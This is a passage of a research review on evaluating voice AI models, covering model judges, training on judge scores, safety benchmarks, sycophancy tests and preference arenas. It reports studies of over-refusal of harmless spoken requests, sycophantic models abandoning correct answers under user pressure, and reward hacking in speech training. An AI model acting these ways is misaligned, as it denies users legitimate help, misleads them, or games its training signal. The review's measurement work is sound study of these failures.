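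Larger gains are possible on direct questions about the audio. Training in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) raised two models' accuracy by 12.8 to 44.4 percentage points on tasks where a transcript helps least, while their accuracy on questions about the words changed by no more than one point. These tasks tested understanding rather than judging, and the results for Gemini suggest that a model can recognise an emotion and still not use it when judging a reply.

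### Training a speech model on a judge's scores

Developers also use judges to train speech models with reinforcement learning. The model produces several replies to the same recording, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If the judge can't detect differences in tone, emphasis or emotion, the model may not learn to handle them well.

A judge that ignores the voice might give reply A four points and reply B three for both recordings of "I'm fine". Training will then teach the model to say "Good, let's carry on then" to everyone, including the user in distress. A judge with 65% accuracy may be no safer. If it makes errors equally often on both recordings, it still chooses the right reply more often, and the model can learn slowly. But a judge could also reach 65% by choosing the sympathetic reply for 95% of the distressed recordings and, wrongly,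 for 65% of the calm ones. Training would then produce a model that comforts people who are fine.

Yang and colleagues show that a better judge can make this kind of training work. They used their staged judge to score 320,000 replies, trained a smaller, faster model to imitate its scores, and used that model to supply the rewards for Kimi-Audio. On their benchmark's five-point scale, Kimi-Audio rose from 2.35 to 3.96 after learning from example replies and to 4.38 after reinforcement learning. A closely related judge supplied both the rewards and these final scores, so some improvement was to be expected, but they report that human ratings confirmed it. Reinforcement learning didn't help when the model had learned from only five hours of example replies, because it produced too few good answers.

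Chen and colleagues took a more cautious approach. They warn that a model can learn to produce speech that scores well and sounds unnatural, which researchers call reward hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that supplied their rewards, had within-prompt correlations of only 0.15 and 0.29 with people on sound. They therefore let its scores change only the choice of words and used recorded examples to keep the speech stable. Their training objective combines the two:

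Loss = (1 − λ) × loss on examples + λ × reinforcement loss on text

The weight λ never exceeds 0.8. It rises when at least one of the model's replies is acceptable and the judge's scores clearly separate good replies from bad ones.

The results support using the judge's scores to train only a model's words and not its sound, although they don't prove that the judge's hearing was the problem. VITA-Audio began with an expressiveness score of 2.55 out of 5. Direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, lowered this to 1.22 when it adjusted both words and sound, but left it at 2.56 when it adjusted only words. Adjusting both also lowered the average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests from 55.0 to 35.1, so the damage wasn't limited to the voice. Chen and colleagues found that speech involves so many small choices that a single score per reply gives poor guidance about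 any of them, which would be a problem even with a perfect judge.

Their combined method scored 2.91 for expressiveness, but Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned both that score and the training rewards. A blind comparison on 80 items is therefore stronger evidence. People found the trained model more natural on 66% of the items and the original more natural on 20%.

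## Do automated safety scores for voice models match human judgement?

Automated judges can agree well with trained raters on whether the words of a reply are safe, but the direct evidence for speech comes mainly from one study, in which people and models followed the same marking scheme. The main preference studies can't show whether ordinary users prefer the safer answer.

### Counting refusals

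Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceBench*, used a synthesiser to read aloud 520 written requests for harmful help. A program counted a text reply as safe if it contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and each system's safety score was the share of its replies counted as safe. Chen and colleagues didn't assess how the replies sounded, partly because not every system could speak. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) still uses this score, on the premise that a safe assistant must firmly reject harmful instructions.

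The rule wrongly counts a reply as safe if it begins with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway, and as unsafe if the system misheard the request and talked about something unrelated and harmless. The second error may have been common. VITA, an open speech model, refused 95.2% of the harmful requests when they were typed and 26.7% when they were spoken, but its accuracy on factual questions also fell, from 76.1% when typed to 24.6% when spoken. It evidently misunderstood a lot of speech, so some of its "unsafe" replies may have been irrelevant and harmless.

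A model judge that reads the whole reply can avoid these errors, but its scores need to be checked against human ones. *AHELM* includes such a check for GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o gave the same score as a person on 50.8% of 197 answers and came within one point on 83.8%. Those scores measured how well an answer matched a reference text, so the check doesn't validate the benchmark's safety results, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53.3% of adversarial spoken requests.

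### What a transcript leaves out

Some requests seem harmless as text but are risky from a particular speaker, such as a child asking how to use a power drill or someone with slurred speech asking for directions to drive home. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on such requests. A text model and a human reviewer first confirmed that a neutral adult could ask each question and expect a straight answer. The instructions to each system mentioned that the right response might depend on the voice or the background, but didn't explain how. A reply earned credit only if it acknowledged the cue and then either gave a warning or declined.

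The table compares these results with the same systems' refusals of openly harmful spoken requests. All figures are for English.

| System | Refused harmful requests | Acknowledged a child's voice | Acknowledged slurred speech | Acknowledged anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni (thinking) | 98.4% | 2.5% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
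| GPT-4o-Audio | 97.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-Audio (thinking) | 95.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-Audio | 94.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.2% | 35.5% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.1% | 34.0% | 70.7% | 5.0% |

The two Gemini models refused the fewest harmful requests but were the only ones to acknowledge a child's voice with any regularity. Kendall's τ between refusal rates and the results for slurred speech is −0.43, which could easily be chance with only eight systems, and the refusal rates are all close together. Still, a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a system will take account of who is speaking.

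Only some of these failures happen because the model missed the cue. Across English and Chinese recordings, Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but acknowledged this in only 0.5% of its replies. Similarly, model judges can often name a speaker's emotion but fail to use it.

A transcript can also make a correct answer look dangerous. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines alarming sentences with background sounds that explain them, such as the noise of an emergency response. In a sample of the clips, human annotators judged 92.0% of the sentences harmful when taken on their own, but 95.3% of the full recordings harmless. A judge with only the transcript would treat the request as harmful and count a refusal as a success.

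Yang and colleagues measured how often 12 audio models wrongly refused the full recordings (O) and how often they correctly refused the sentences alone (T), and combined the two:

Balanced score = 2 · T · (1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

Qwen2-Audio wrongly refused 17.8% of the harmless recordings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 66.2%. Their balanced scores were 82.8% and 48.0%. Solving the formula for T shows that both models correctly refused about 83% of the harmful sentences. A benchmark that counted only refusals of harmful speech would therefore rate them about equally safe, even though Gemini refused nearly four times as many harmless recordings.

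A system can also draw unjustified conclusions about a speaker. One test in *AHELM* plays a sentence such as "Can you hand me that keyboard?" in a man's or a woman's voice and asks whether the speaker is more likely to be a programmer or a typist. The correct answer is "unclear". A single transcript can't show whether the voice influenced the guess, so a tester has to compare the two recordings. Wang and colleagues asked systems to infer details such as a speaker's income, education and weight from a voice clip. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of these questions, while MiMo-Audio refused 0.1%.

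All of these tests score the system's words and not how it sounds, so a harmless sentence spoken in a hostile or seductive voice would pass them.

### Do safety judges agree with trained raters?

Few studies have compared automated and human safety verdicts on the same replies to speech. The most direct comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who used the text model DeepSeek-V3 as their judge. They took 480 replies from five of their tasks and had DeepSeek-V3, two other language models and three people label each one. The possible labels were direct answer, warning followed by an answer, refusal, and unusable. The people were graduate-level researchers, fluent in English and Chinese, who didn't know which system had produced each reply.

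Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. For all six raters together it was 0.78, compared with 0.83 among the three people and 0.81 among the three models. The figure that matters most, agreement between a model and a person, isn't among these, but the others allow an estimate. Six raters form 15 pairs, of which three are two people, three are two models and nine are one of each. If the overall figure is roughly an average over pairs,

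κ(all) ≈ [3·κ(people) + 3·κ(models) + 9·κ(mixed)] / 15

which gives about 0.75 for the mixed pairs.

| Cue in the recording | Two people | Two models | A model and a person (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Anger | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Slurred speech | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Child in the background | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe sound in the background | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

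The models matched people well, but not quite as well as people matched one another. The gap was largest for anger, which was also the cue people agreed on least. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly stricter than the human majority. For each system, the share of replies it gave credit to was either the same as the majority's or up to 3.1 percentage points lower. It also ranked the seven systems in this check much as people did, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.92 across the five tasks, though Gemini 3 Pro's large lead on some tasks made this agreement easier to reach.

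The raters had the judge's marking scheme and 20 worked examples, so the study shows that a model can apply the scheme much as a trained person does, but not that people without the scheme would call the same replies unsafe. For example, a reply earns no credit if it suggests asking a grown-up for help with the drill but doesn't mention that the speaker sounds like a child, although many parents would be content with it. People might also disagree about whether an angry adult who asks how to use a newly sharpened kitchen knife needs calming down first.

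The judge's task was also easier than safety judging in general, because the benchmark's designers already knew which cue each recording contained. DeepSeek-V3, which can't process audio, only had to check whether the reply took account of that cue. In real conversations, a judge would first have to detect the cue, such as the presence of a child.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges can detect the harm themselves. They turned 100 safe spoken dialogues into 24,000 unsafe versions, each with one turn rewritten and spoken by a synthesiser. The new turns covered eight categories, including hate, deception and self-harm, at five levels of severity. Five people listened to 160 dialogues, with the text in front of them, and marked each as safe or unsafe. They identified 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues, including 90% of those at the mildest level, but also marked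 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. They agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

This confirms that people hear the dialogues as intended, but Ivry and Watanabe did not compare the judges' scores with the raters' on those 160 dialogues. The judges gave each dialogue a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the main measure was

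Sensitivity = the smallest, over the five severity levels, of (average score of safe dialogues − average score at that level)

Llama 3.1 8B, which received only text, had a sensitivity of 0.457 with perfect transcripts. Its sensitivity dropped to 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper, although Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe say this is because the harm often depends on a few words, so one mistake can remove it. An automated score that relies on transcription may therefore miss harm that a listener would catch, even when the word error rate is low.

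Giving the judge audio as well as the transcript helped in some respects. The share of severity levels it put in the right order rose from about 0.54 to 0.71 for hate and from 0.61 to 0.76 for deception. But the benefit varied with the model. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had a negative sensitivity whether it had text, audio or both, which means it scored the unsafe dialogues as safer than the originals for at least one level of severity.

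### Do users prefer the safer answer?

An automated safety judge could agree perfectly with trained raters and still fail to predict which replies users prefer. On Talk Arena, where Li and colleagues collected votes on written replies to spoken questions, systems lost votes when they refused to answer. One participant, who rejected a model for refusing a question, said "it claims it is political, which it is not".

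That complaint is about a refusal the user considered unjustified, and a system that made fewer such refusals would be more popular without being any less safe. Most participants asked for facts, advice or small talk, so their votes are weak evidence of how people react when a system is right to refuse. The results do suggest that a system would lose votes for the wrongful refusals Yang and colleagues counted, but those refusals would not lower its score on a safety benchmark that rewards every refusal, and might even raise it.

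The live conversations don't settle the question either. Gan and colleagues asked participants for a single rating of "response quality", defined as the accuracy, safety, relevance and helpfulness of the answers. If a system declines to give a caller a drug dose, one participant may lower the rating because the answer was unhelpful, another may raise it because the answer was cautious, and the average would hide both reactions. The rating's correlation with overall satisfaction therefore isn't evidence either way about whether users value safety. The participants were mostly chatting, planning or running errands, so few of them probably had much reason to think about safety.

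Asking the two questions separately would avoid this. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal assistants, gives each conversation one score for safety and another for helpfulness. Across 300 conversations, its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched manual verdicts 89.7% of the time for safety and 88.0% for helpfulness. Those figures don't show how well a judge would do on speech, but a speech study with the same design could report how often people prefer the less safe of two answers.

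The conflict may be sharper for voice than for text, because a voice system has to guess who is speaking. Gemini 3 Pro identified the speaker's age group correctly in 76.0% of Wang and colleagues' recordings, compared with 95.0% for people. A system that acted on every guess would sometimes mistake an adult with a light voice for a child and tell them to get a parent. The adult would probably rate that response poorly, but the score for acknowledging a child's voice doesn't penalize the mistake.

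Ordinary people also disagree about what is safe. In *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark for child safety, parents compared pairs of answers and could call them roughly equal. On 120 pairs that two parents judged, their verdicts differed 29.2% of the time. A clinician annotated the clinical categories, and a child-safety practitioner calibrated the severity of predation and grooming. Votes from voice assistant users may not be an adequate substitute for such specialists.

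### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is another way a model can please people without serving them. With audio, a user may contradict what is in the recording, for example by playing a smoke alarm and insisting that it is a ringtone. Agreeing may please the user but could be dangerous.

Yao and colleagues tested this with 4,319 questions about sounds, speech, arithmetic and moral situations. Each model first answered normally. The user then asked "Are you sure?", rejected the answer more or less firmly, or suggested a different one. In a fourth version, the question itself contained a false premise about the recording. The recording and the question stayed the same otherwise, so a model that had answered correctly had no good reason to change its mind. Yao and colleagues also tested whether models accept valid corrections, because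 a model that never changed its mind would be just as unhelpful:

Misled = correct answers that changed / all answers correct at first

Corrected = wrong answers that became right / all answers wrong at first

On average, false premises misled the models most, and asking "Are you sure?" usually misled them less. When the user suggested an answer or built one into the question, most of the answers that changed matched the user's suggestion. The share was above 60% in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and question set for which Yao and colleagues report it, and it reached 99.35% in one. Explicit suggestions also raised the misled rate more often than the corrected rate.

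Guessing can raise the corrected rate. If a user rejects a wrong answer to a four-option question and the model picks one of the other three at random, it will be right a third of the time. A model that gives way to any objection can therefore appear to accept corrections well, so the two rates can only be interpreted together.

Yao and colleagues checked the answers against known facts and didn't ask people which replies they preferred, so the study doesn't show that listeners reward sycophancy. But their results point to a risk for any ranking based on votes. A voter who believes the alarm is a ringtone has good reason to choose the system that agrees, and the vote wouldn't reveal the mistake. A safety judge given only the transcript would be no better able to detect it, because the conversation would read as a friendly exchange about a phone.

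## How should listeners' preferences be collected?

The right way to collect votes depends on what they are for. A company choosing a system to take bookings needs the opinions of people making bookings, and one choosing an everyday assistant needs the opinions of people asking their own questions. The method can also reverse a result. In 2026, voters in one arena preferred OpenAI's GPT Realtime to its successor, GPT Realtime 1.5, while voters in another preferred the successor.

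### Paid panel or real users?

Researchers who pay a panel can choose the listeners and check that they can hear differences. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), 1,915 native speakers compared seven speech synthesisers in ten Indian languages. Candidates first had to tell a clean recording from a degraded one, then justify their choices in a second test. Those who passed both tests received training.

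Screening listeners can change the ranking of systems. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) had workers with good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate three synthesisers and real recordings. They then gave 90 such workers ten pairs of clips, each with one real and one synthetic voice. More than half showed no consistent preference for the real voice. The 29 who chose it more than 70% of the time then rated the original clips.

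| Voice | Workers with good records | Workers who passed the listening test |
|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| Tacotron2 | 3.61 | 3.51 |
| VITS | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Real recordings | 3.74 | 4.16 |

Without the listening test used to screen raters, VITS would have seemed as natural as human speech, and FastSpeech2 better than Tacotron2. The test selected people who prefer real voices, which partly explains why real recordings were rated higher after screening. It less easily explains why the two weaker synthesisers, Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2, swapped ranks.

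Real users have their own needs, but they may not be typical either. Voice Showdown, Scale AI's arena, collects votes on ChatLab, a chat platform that was open only to the company's own contributors until March 2026. According to VentureBeat, there are more than 500,000 of these contributors, who work as annotators, labeling data for AI developers. In the text version of the arena, voters had a median age of 31, 88.6% had a college degree and only 7.4% were 55 or older, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

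Raters' ages can considerably affect how models rank. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 text models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over.

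Researchers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting each group's results by its share of the population. Suppose a system wins 60% of votes from people under 35 and 40% from everyone else. If 58% of voters are under 35, it wins 51.6% overall. If only 30% of the population is under 35, its weighted share is 46%, and it loses. This method requires enough voters in every group, and it can't correct for differences the researchers didn't record, such as experience in judging AI answers.

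### One reply or a whole conversation?

Listening to recordings is the easiest task to control. In their tests with difficult callers and poor phone lines, Ayllon and colleagues played the same recorded user to every system, so no system had a clearer or more patient caller than another. However, the raters were only listening to calls about someone else's problem.

Live conversations are more realistic but harder to compare. If one model gives a short answer and another a long tutorial, the user's next questions will differ. Petrova and colleagues therefore sent each typed message to both models and showed the two replies side by side. This kept the user's words identical, although each new message had to make sense as a response to both replies. Two spoken replies can't be played at once, so the Speech Agent Arena has participants follow a script in two separate calls, one to each system.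 Participants have had practice by the second call, so each system needs to come first about equally often.

Researchers also have to decide how much of each system to standardise. Running every model in the same software, as Gan and colleagues did, helps isolate the model's contribution. In the Speech Agent Arena, Artificial Analysis tests pipelines with the vendor's default settings or in a configuration the vendor requests. These setups are closer to what a customer would buy, but the results don't show which component caused a difference between systems.

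### Votes and ratings

Votes avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. In the same 2023 study, Chiang and colleagues had Americans from two recruitment websites rate identical clips. Average ratings for the three synthesisers and the real recordings ranged from 3.73 to 3.87 on Mechanical Turk and from 2.81 to 4.12 on Prolific. Ayllon and colleagues use a statistical model to remove the effect of strict and lenient raters, but it can't recover differences that raters didn't hear.

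The main choice when collecting votes is whether to allow ties. Petrova and colleagues' participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The Speech Agent Arena allows no ties, so callers with no preference have to pick arbitrarily, which moves win rates towards 50%. Voice Showdown offers "both good" and "both bad", but counts either as half a win for each system, so the ranking doesn't reflect which of the two a listener chose.

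To learn why raters preferred one voice over another, Anand and colleagues had them choose an overall winner, locked that choice, and then asked about six qualities, including expressiveness and background noise. Locking the choice prevents the detailed questions from changing it, but the choice can still influence the answers. A program correctly predicted the overall choice from the six answers 86.1% of the time in languages it had not trained on, perhaps partly because people rated their chosen voice higher on everything.

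### Hiding which system is speaking

Voice Showdown shows that keeping a spoken comparison blind takes a lot of work. ChatLab also sends fewer than 5% of users' voice prompts to a second model and asks the user to compare the two replies. Gosai and colleagues exclude prompts shorter than five seconds and fillers such as "okay". The prompts cover more than 60 languages, but 65% of votes are on English prompts. More than half of the votes come after the first turn of a conversation.

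Users would recognise the voice they have been talking to even with the names removed, so the current model switches to another voice from its catalogue, and the opponent uses a voice of the same gender. Gosai and colleagues found almost no preference for or against the current model. This suggests that the disguise works on average, although a user familiar with a rival product might still recognise its voice.

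The drawback of changing voices is that the ranking combines the votes for all of a model's voices, so it doesn't show how any particular voice would do. The voice affects how listeners vote. For one model, Gosai and colleagues report that the best voice won 30 percentage points more often than the worst. If both voices faced the same opponents, that is a difference of at least 215 Elo points, more than the 140 points between the first and last of the six speech-to-speech systems. Some of the difference may be chance, since these are the best and worst of several voices.

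ChatLab also holds back the faster reply until the slower one is ready. This keeps speed from affecting the vote, which is useful for comparing answers but hides a difference that customers would notice. The Speech Agent Arena leaves each system's delays in place.

The order of the replies has a small effect on votes. Reply A always plays first, and in the arena's statistical model it has an advantage of 0.05 in log-odds, which would give it 51.2% of the votes between two equal systems. The published scores correct for this advantage.

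Users must hear at least three seconds of each reply before they vote. That prevents voting without listening, but three seconds often covers only the first sentence. Transcripts are also on the screen, so a user can listen briefly to both voices and read the rest. The votes therefore reflect both listening and reading.

### How many raters, and what to ask them

Anand and colleagues tested how many raters a stable ranking needs by comparing rankings from smaller groups with the ranking from the full panel. Reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.95 took about 100 raters for seven systems and 200 for five. Five systems may have needed more raters because the target is stricter for a shorter list. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 with seven systems, which still meets the target, but to 0.90 with five. Both rankings also needed about 1,000 different sentences.

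These figures apply to systems that mostly differed clearly, with win rates from 19% to 70%. Even with all 120,000 comparisons, ElevenLabs v3 and Sonic 3 tied for second place.

Many studies are much smaller. *Emilia2* (2026), which introduces a dataset for generating long passages of speech, used ten raters, with two for each item. The protocol in *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) labels results from fewer than 16 raters preliminary and treats ratings as unreliable if the raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) is below 0.5.

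Low agreement can reflect differences in taste as well as careless rating. The Pashto protocol repeats some clips, which helps tell these apart. Someone who rates the same clip 2 and then 5 is unreliable, while someone who gives it 2 both times may have different taste.

The wording of the instructions matters too. Chiang and colleagues tested four sets of instructions with raters on Prolific. VITS, one of three speech synthesisers, averaged 3.98 when raters judged only distortion, and 2.95 when they were told to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise. It ranked first of the three in the first case and last in the second, though only by 0.01 points. Each set of instructions went to a different group of nine people, so differences between the groups may account for some of the change.

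*How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 320 listeners. The researchers asked four versions of the question about English sentences read by Americans and by Japanese learners. The table gives average ratings for recordings of real people, with noise removed.

| Listeners rated how… | English listeners: American speakers | English listeners: Japanese speakers | Japanese listeners: American speakers | Japanese listeners: Japanese speakers |
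|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural it sounds | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| human-like it sounds | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| natural it sounds as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| natural it sounds as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

Onda and colleagues found that English listeners rated the naturalness of real people with Japanese accents at only 2.75 on average. Asking about human-likeness instead reduced the gap between the two accents from 1.53 points to 1.06 among English listeners, and from 0.90 to 0.35 among Japanese listeners. The researchers also played versions of the recordings that three programs had resynthesised. These versions ranked in largely the same order whichever question listeners answered, but the differences between them sometimes became very small.

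Instructions to listeners don't always change a ranking, but readers need to know them to interpret the scores. When Chiang and colleagues surveyed 80 speech-synthesis papers from a 2022 conference, 51 left out the instructions and 62 didn't name the recruitment platform. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to cite the protocol they followed and advise reviewers not to demand a general naturalness test where it would make little sense.

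### Payment, consent and voice privacy

A fixed fee can reward raters for rushing. Chiang and colleagues paid Prolific raters $10 for 200 clips. Raters given the shortest instructions took 32 minutes on average, earning about $19 an hour, while those given the most detailed took 52 minutes, earning about $12 an hour. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour and used a language model to detect low-effort messages. They gave participants feedback and removed those with three warnings, who made up fewer than 1.6% of the total.

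Voice Showdown's voters get free access to models instead of money. A Scale AI product manager described participation in the text arena as "voluntary and unpaid" in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI says users can skip a comparison or opt out of voting. VentureBeat reports that ChatLab switches voters to the model they chose, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. The 2025 report on the text arena describes only a nudge to switch, which is a weaker incentive.

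Ayllon and colleagues obtained informed consent from all their raters. People who talk to a system, rather than rate recorded clips, provide their voices as well as their opinions, so their consent should also cover how long the recordings are kept, who can hear them and whether developers can train on them.

Under its privacy rules for the text arena, Scale AI uses software to mask names and contact details, and analyses only groups of at least 100 users. Masking a transcript wouldn't make a recording anonymous, because the voice can identify the speaker and other people may be audible in the background. Gosai and colleagues want to study accents and recording environments, which requires the original sound.

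Scripts reduce this risk. In its example of a dental booking, Artificial Analysis gives the caller an invented name, date of birth and phone number. It doesn't publish participants' recordings or transcripts, and says it will release examples only with consent and after removing personal information.

### When is length part of quality?

The preference for longer answers is strong in Scale AI's text arena, where replies won 67% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the other reply, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Style control tries to separate this preference from the strength of the system. Voice Showdown uses the same formula as the text arena:

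P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁φ₁ + γ₂φ₂ + …)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β_A and β_B are the strengths of systems A and B. Each φ is a difference between the replies, such as A's length minus B's, and each γ is the weight voters give to that difference. A program estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes, then ranks the systems by strength alone.

Suppose a concise system wins half the votes against a wordy one, but the wordy one would win 60% because of its extra length if the two were equally strong. The length term for the concise system is then −ln(0.6/0.4) = −0.41. To offset this and win half the votes, the concise system must be stronger by 0.41, or about 70 Elo points.

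The speech-to-speech results from March 2026 show the effect of controlling for length and formatting.

| System | Baseline score | With style control | Change | Change relative to the six-system average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1,060 | 1,075 | +15 | −24 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1,059 | 1,102 | +43 | +4 |
| Grok Voice | 1,024 | 1,093 | +69 | +30 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −39 |
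| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1,015 | +53 | +14 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 | +53 | +14 |

Style control raises the score of every system except Qwen, because the arena fixes Qwen's score at 1,000 and Qwen gives long answers. In the last column, which removes this effect, Grok Voice gains the most and GPT-4o Audio barely changes, although its published score rises by 43 points. Style control reverses the order of three of the 15 pairs: GPT-4o Audio and Grok Voice overtake Gemini, and GPT Realtime overtakes Qwen. Grok Voice's lead over Gemini is within the margin of error.

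The formula gives length the same weight whether the extra words are padding or useful content. If someone asks the time in Tokyo and the answer adds a paragraph about time zones, the added length is a confound. But when a user needs six steps to reset a router and the shorter answer omits two, the longer answer's length is part of its quality. Longer answers tend to contain more information, so the estimated weight may include some of that information's value. Scale AI acknowledges that its model may leave out other factors that affect both style and preference.

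How much a long reply matters also depends on the setting. The Speech Agent Arena's example instructions tell the system to keep its replies short, so a long reply there violates the instructions, and style control might remove the penalty for it. Participants in Gan and colleagues' live conversations also complained about wordiness. Voice Showdown's users can read the transcript and vote after three seconds, so a long reply takes up less of their time.

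Gosai and colleagues publish both the baseline and the controlled scores, which is better than choosing one. The baseline is a better guide to which system these users would choose in its current form. The controlled score helps show whether a developer could gain votes simply by making answers longer. A direct test would have listeners compare short and long answers with the same content.

### Two arenas, opposite results

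The two versions of GPT Realtime show how much human judgments can depend on the setting. The arenas use different reference points, so only the differences between scores within each arena can be compared across arenas.

| | Voice Showdown | Speech Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 944 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Share of votes the scores predict for 1.5 in a direct comparison | 44% | 58% |

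Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. The two systems' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in Voice Showdown, and in the Speech Agent Arena, Artificial Analysis puts the older model's score at 944 ± 27. Style control doesn't explain the reversal either, because it raises both systems' Voice Showdown scores by 53 points.

Language explains part of the 14-percentage-point difference between the arenas' predicted vote shares. GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English, compared with about 10% for its predecessor. But non-English prompts account for about 35% of votes, so the extra mistakes affect only about 3.5% of comparisons. The newer model might also understand other languages less well. However, if it won 58% of English comparisons, as the Speech Agent Arena's scores predict, its share of the rest would have to be as low as 18% to bring its overall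 share down to the other arena's 44%.

The direct comparisons are even harder to explain by language alone. Gosai and colleagues report that GPT Realtime 1.5 lost about three in four comparisons with its predecessor. If it had won 58% of the English comparisons and lost all the others, it would still have won about 38% overall. A loss rate of three in four also implies a gap of about 190 points, but the published gap is 42. The published scores depend on results against every opponent, so an unusually bad record against one of them may not show. The direct record may also be based on few votes.

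The kind of prompt is a more convincing explanation. Voice Showdown's users speak in their own surroundings, and mishearing accounts for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. One user mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" and received information about "Risk Management". A single mistake like this can decide the vote, whereas in the Speech Agent Arena the caller can repeat the name and continue. The system there is also given a role in advance, such as dental receptionist, which makes the caller's likely words easier to recognise.

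The task is a less obvious explanation for the reversal. Gosai and colleagues note that GPT Realtime 1.5 is good at long conversations and at using software tools, but its task success rate in the Speech Agent Arena was slightly lower than its predecessor's. Speed might also have helped it in that arena, since Voice Showdown removes differences in delay. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a delay of 0.82 seconds before GPT Realtime 1.5 began to speak, but speed would explain the reversal only if the older model was slower.

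An English-only comparison of the two models in Voice Showdown would test the language explanation, and having the same people try both tasks would test the others. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* analysis of GPT-5 includes a similar check for text. GPT-5 ranked low when users voted during their own chats. Scale AI then had annotators write prompts to compare models, and in more than 800 comparisons GPT-5 still lost to 11 of its 12 opponents. Changing the setting therefore doesn't always change the result, but both tests used typed chat, so their settings differed less than a user's own question differs from a scripted phone call.

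### Who runs the arenas?

Most of these studies come from organisations that sell related services. Scale AI supplies data to AI developers and prepares analyses of individual voices for model providers. Its announcement of Voice Showdown ends by offering to match readers with its experts. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* notes that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company and that a successful leaderboard could broaden its influence. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of representative panel their study recommends.

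Running an arena can be a large business. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Arena, the company behind the best-known text arena, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. Sacra infers that much of the early revenue came from AI labs and large enterprises. An operator that depends on developers for income has a reason to avoid offending them, although it also needs the public to trust its rankings.

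None of this shows that an operator has altered a result, and some operators have rules that make the rankings harder to manipulate. Scale AI doesn't give outsiders the votes behind its text rankings, and it withholds similar data for 60 days after collection. Developers could still use the older data to train models to suit the same voters. Artificial Analysis keeps all but one of its scenarios private to make such training harder, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. If operators released anonymous votes with the language, order, delay and length of each reply, independent researchers could check the rankings without seeing users' recordings.

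## How is agreement between benchmarks and people calculated, and how certain is it?

With six or seven systems, a correlation between benchmark scores and human judgements is a rough estimate. The main Pearson correlation for live voice conversations is 0.85, which is compatible with a true value from about 0.27 to 0.98. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of systems, so more ratings of the same systems would hardly reduce it.

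### From seven systems to one number

The correlation of 0.85 comes from Gan and colleagues, who compared average scores over 40 benchmark tasks with satisfaction after 776 live conversations. It can be reproduced from their published averages by multiplying each system's distance from the mean satisfaction by its distance from the mean benchmark score. GPT-4o-audio is 0.786 points above the mean satisfaction and 0.0616 above the mean benchmark score, so it contributes 0.048. Ultravox is far below both means and contributes 0.111. The products for the seven systems add up to 0.216, about half of which comes from Ultravox. Dividing this total by 0.253, which reflects how widely the systems spread on both measures, gives 0.85.

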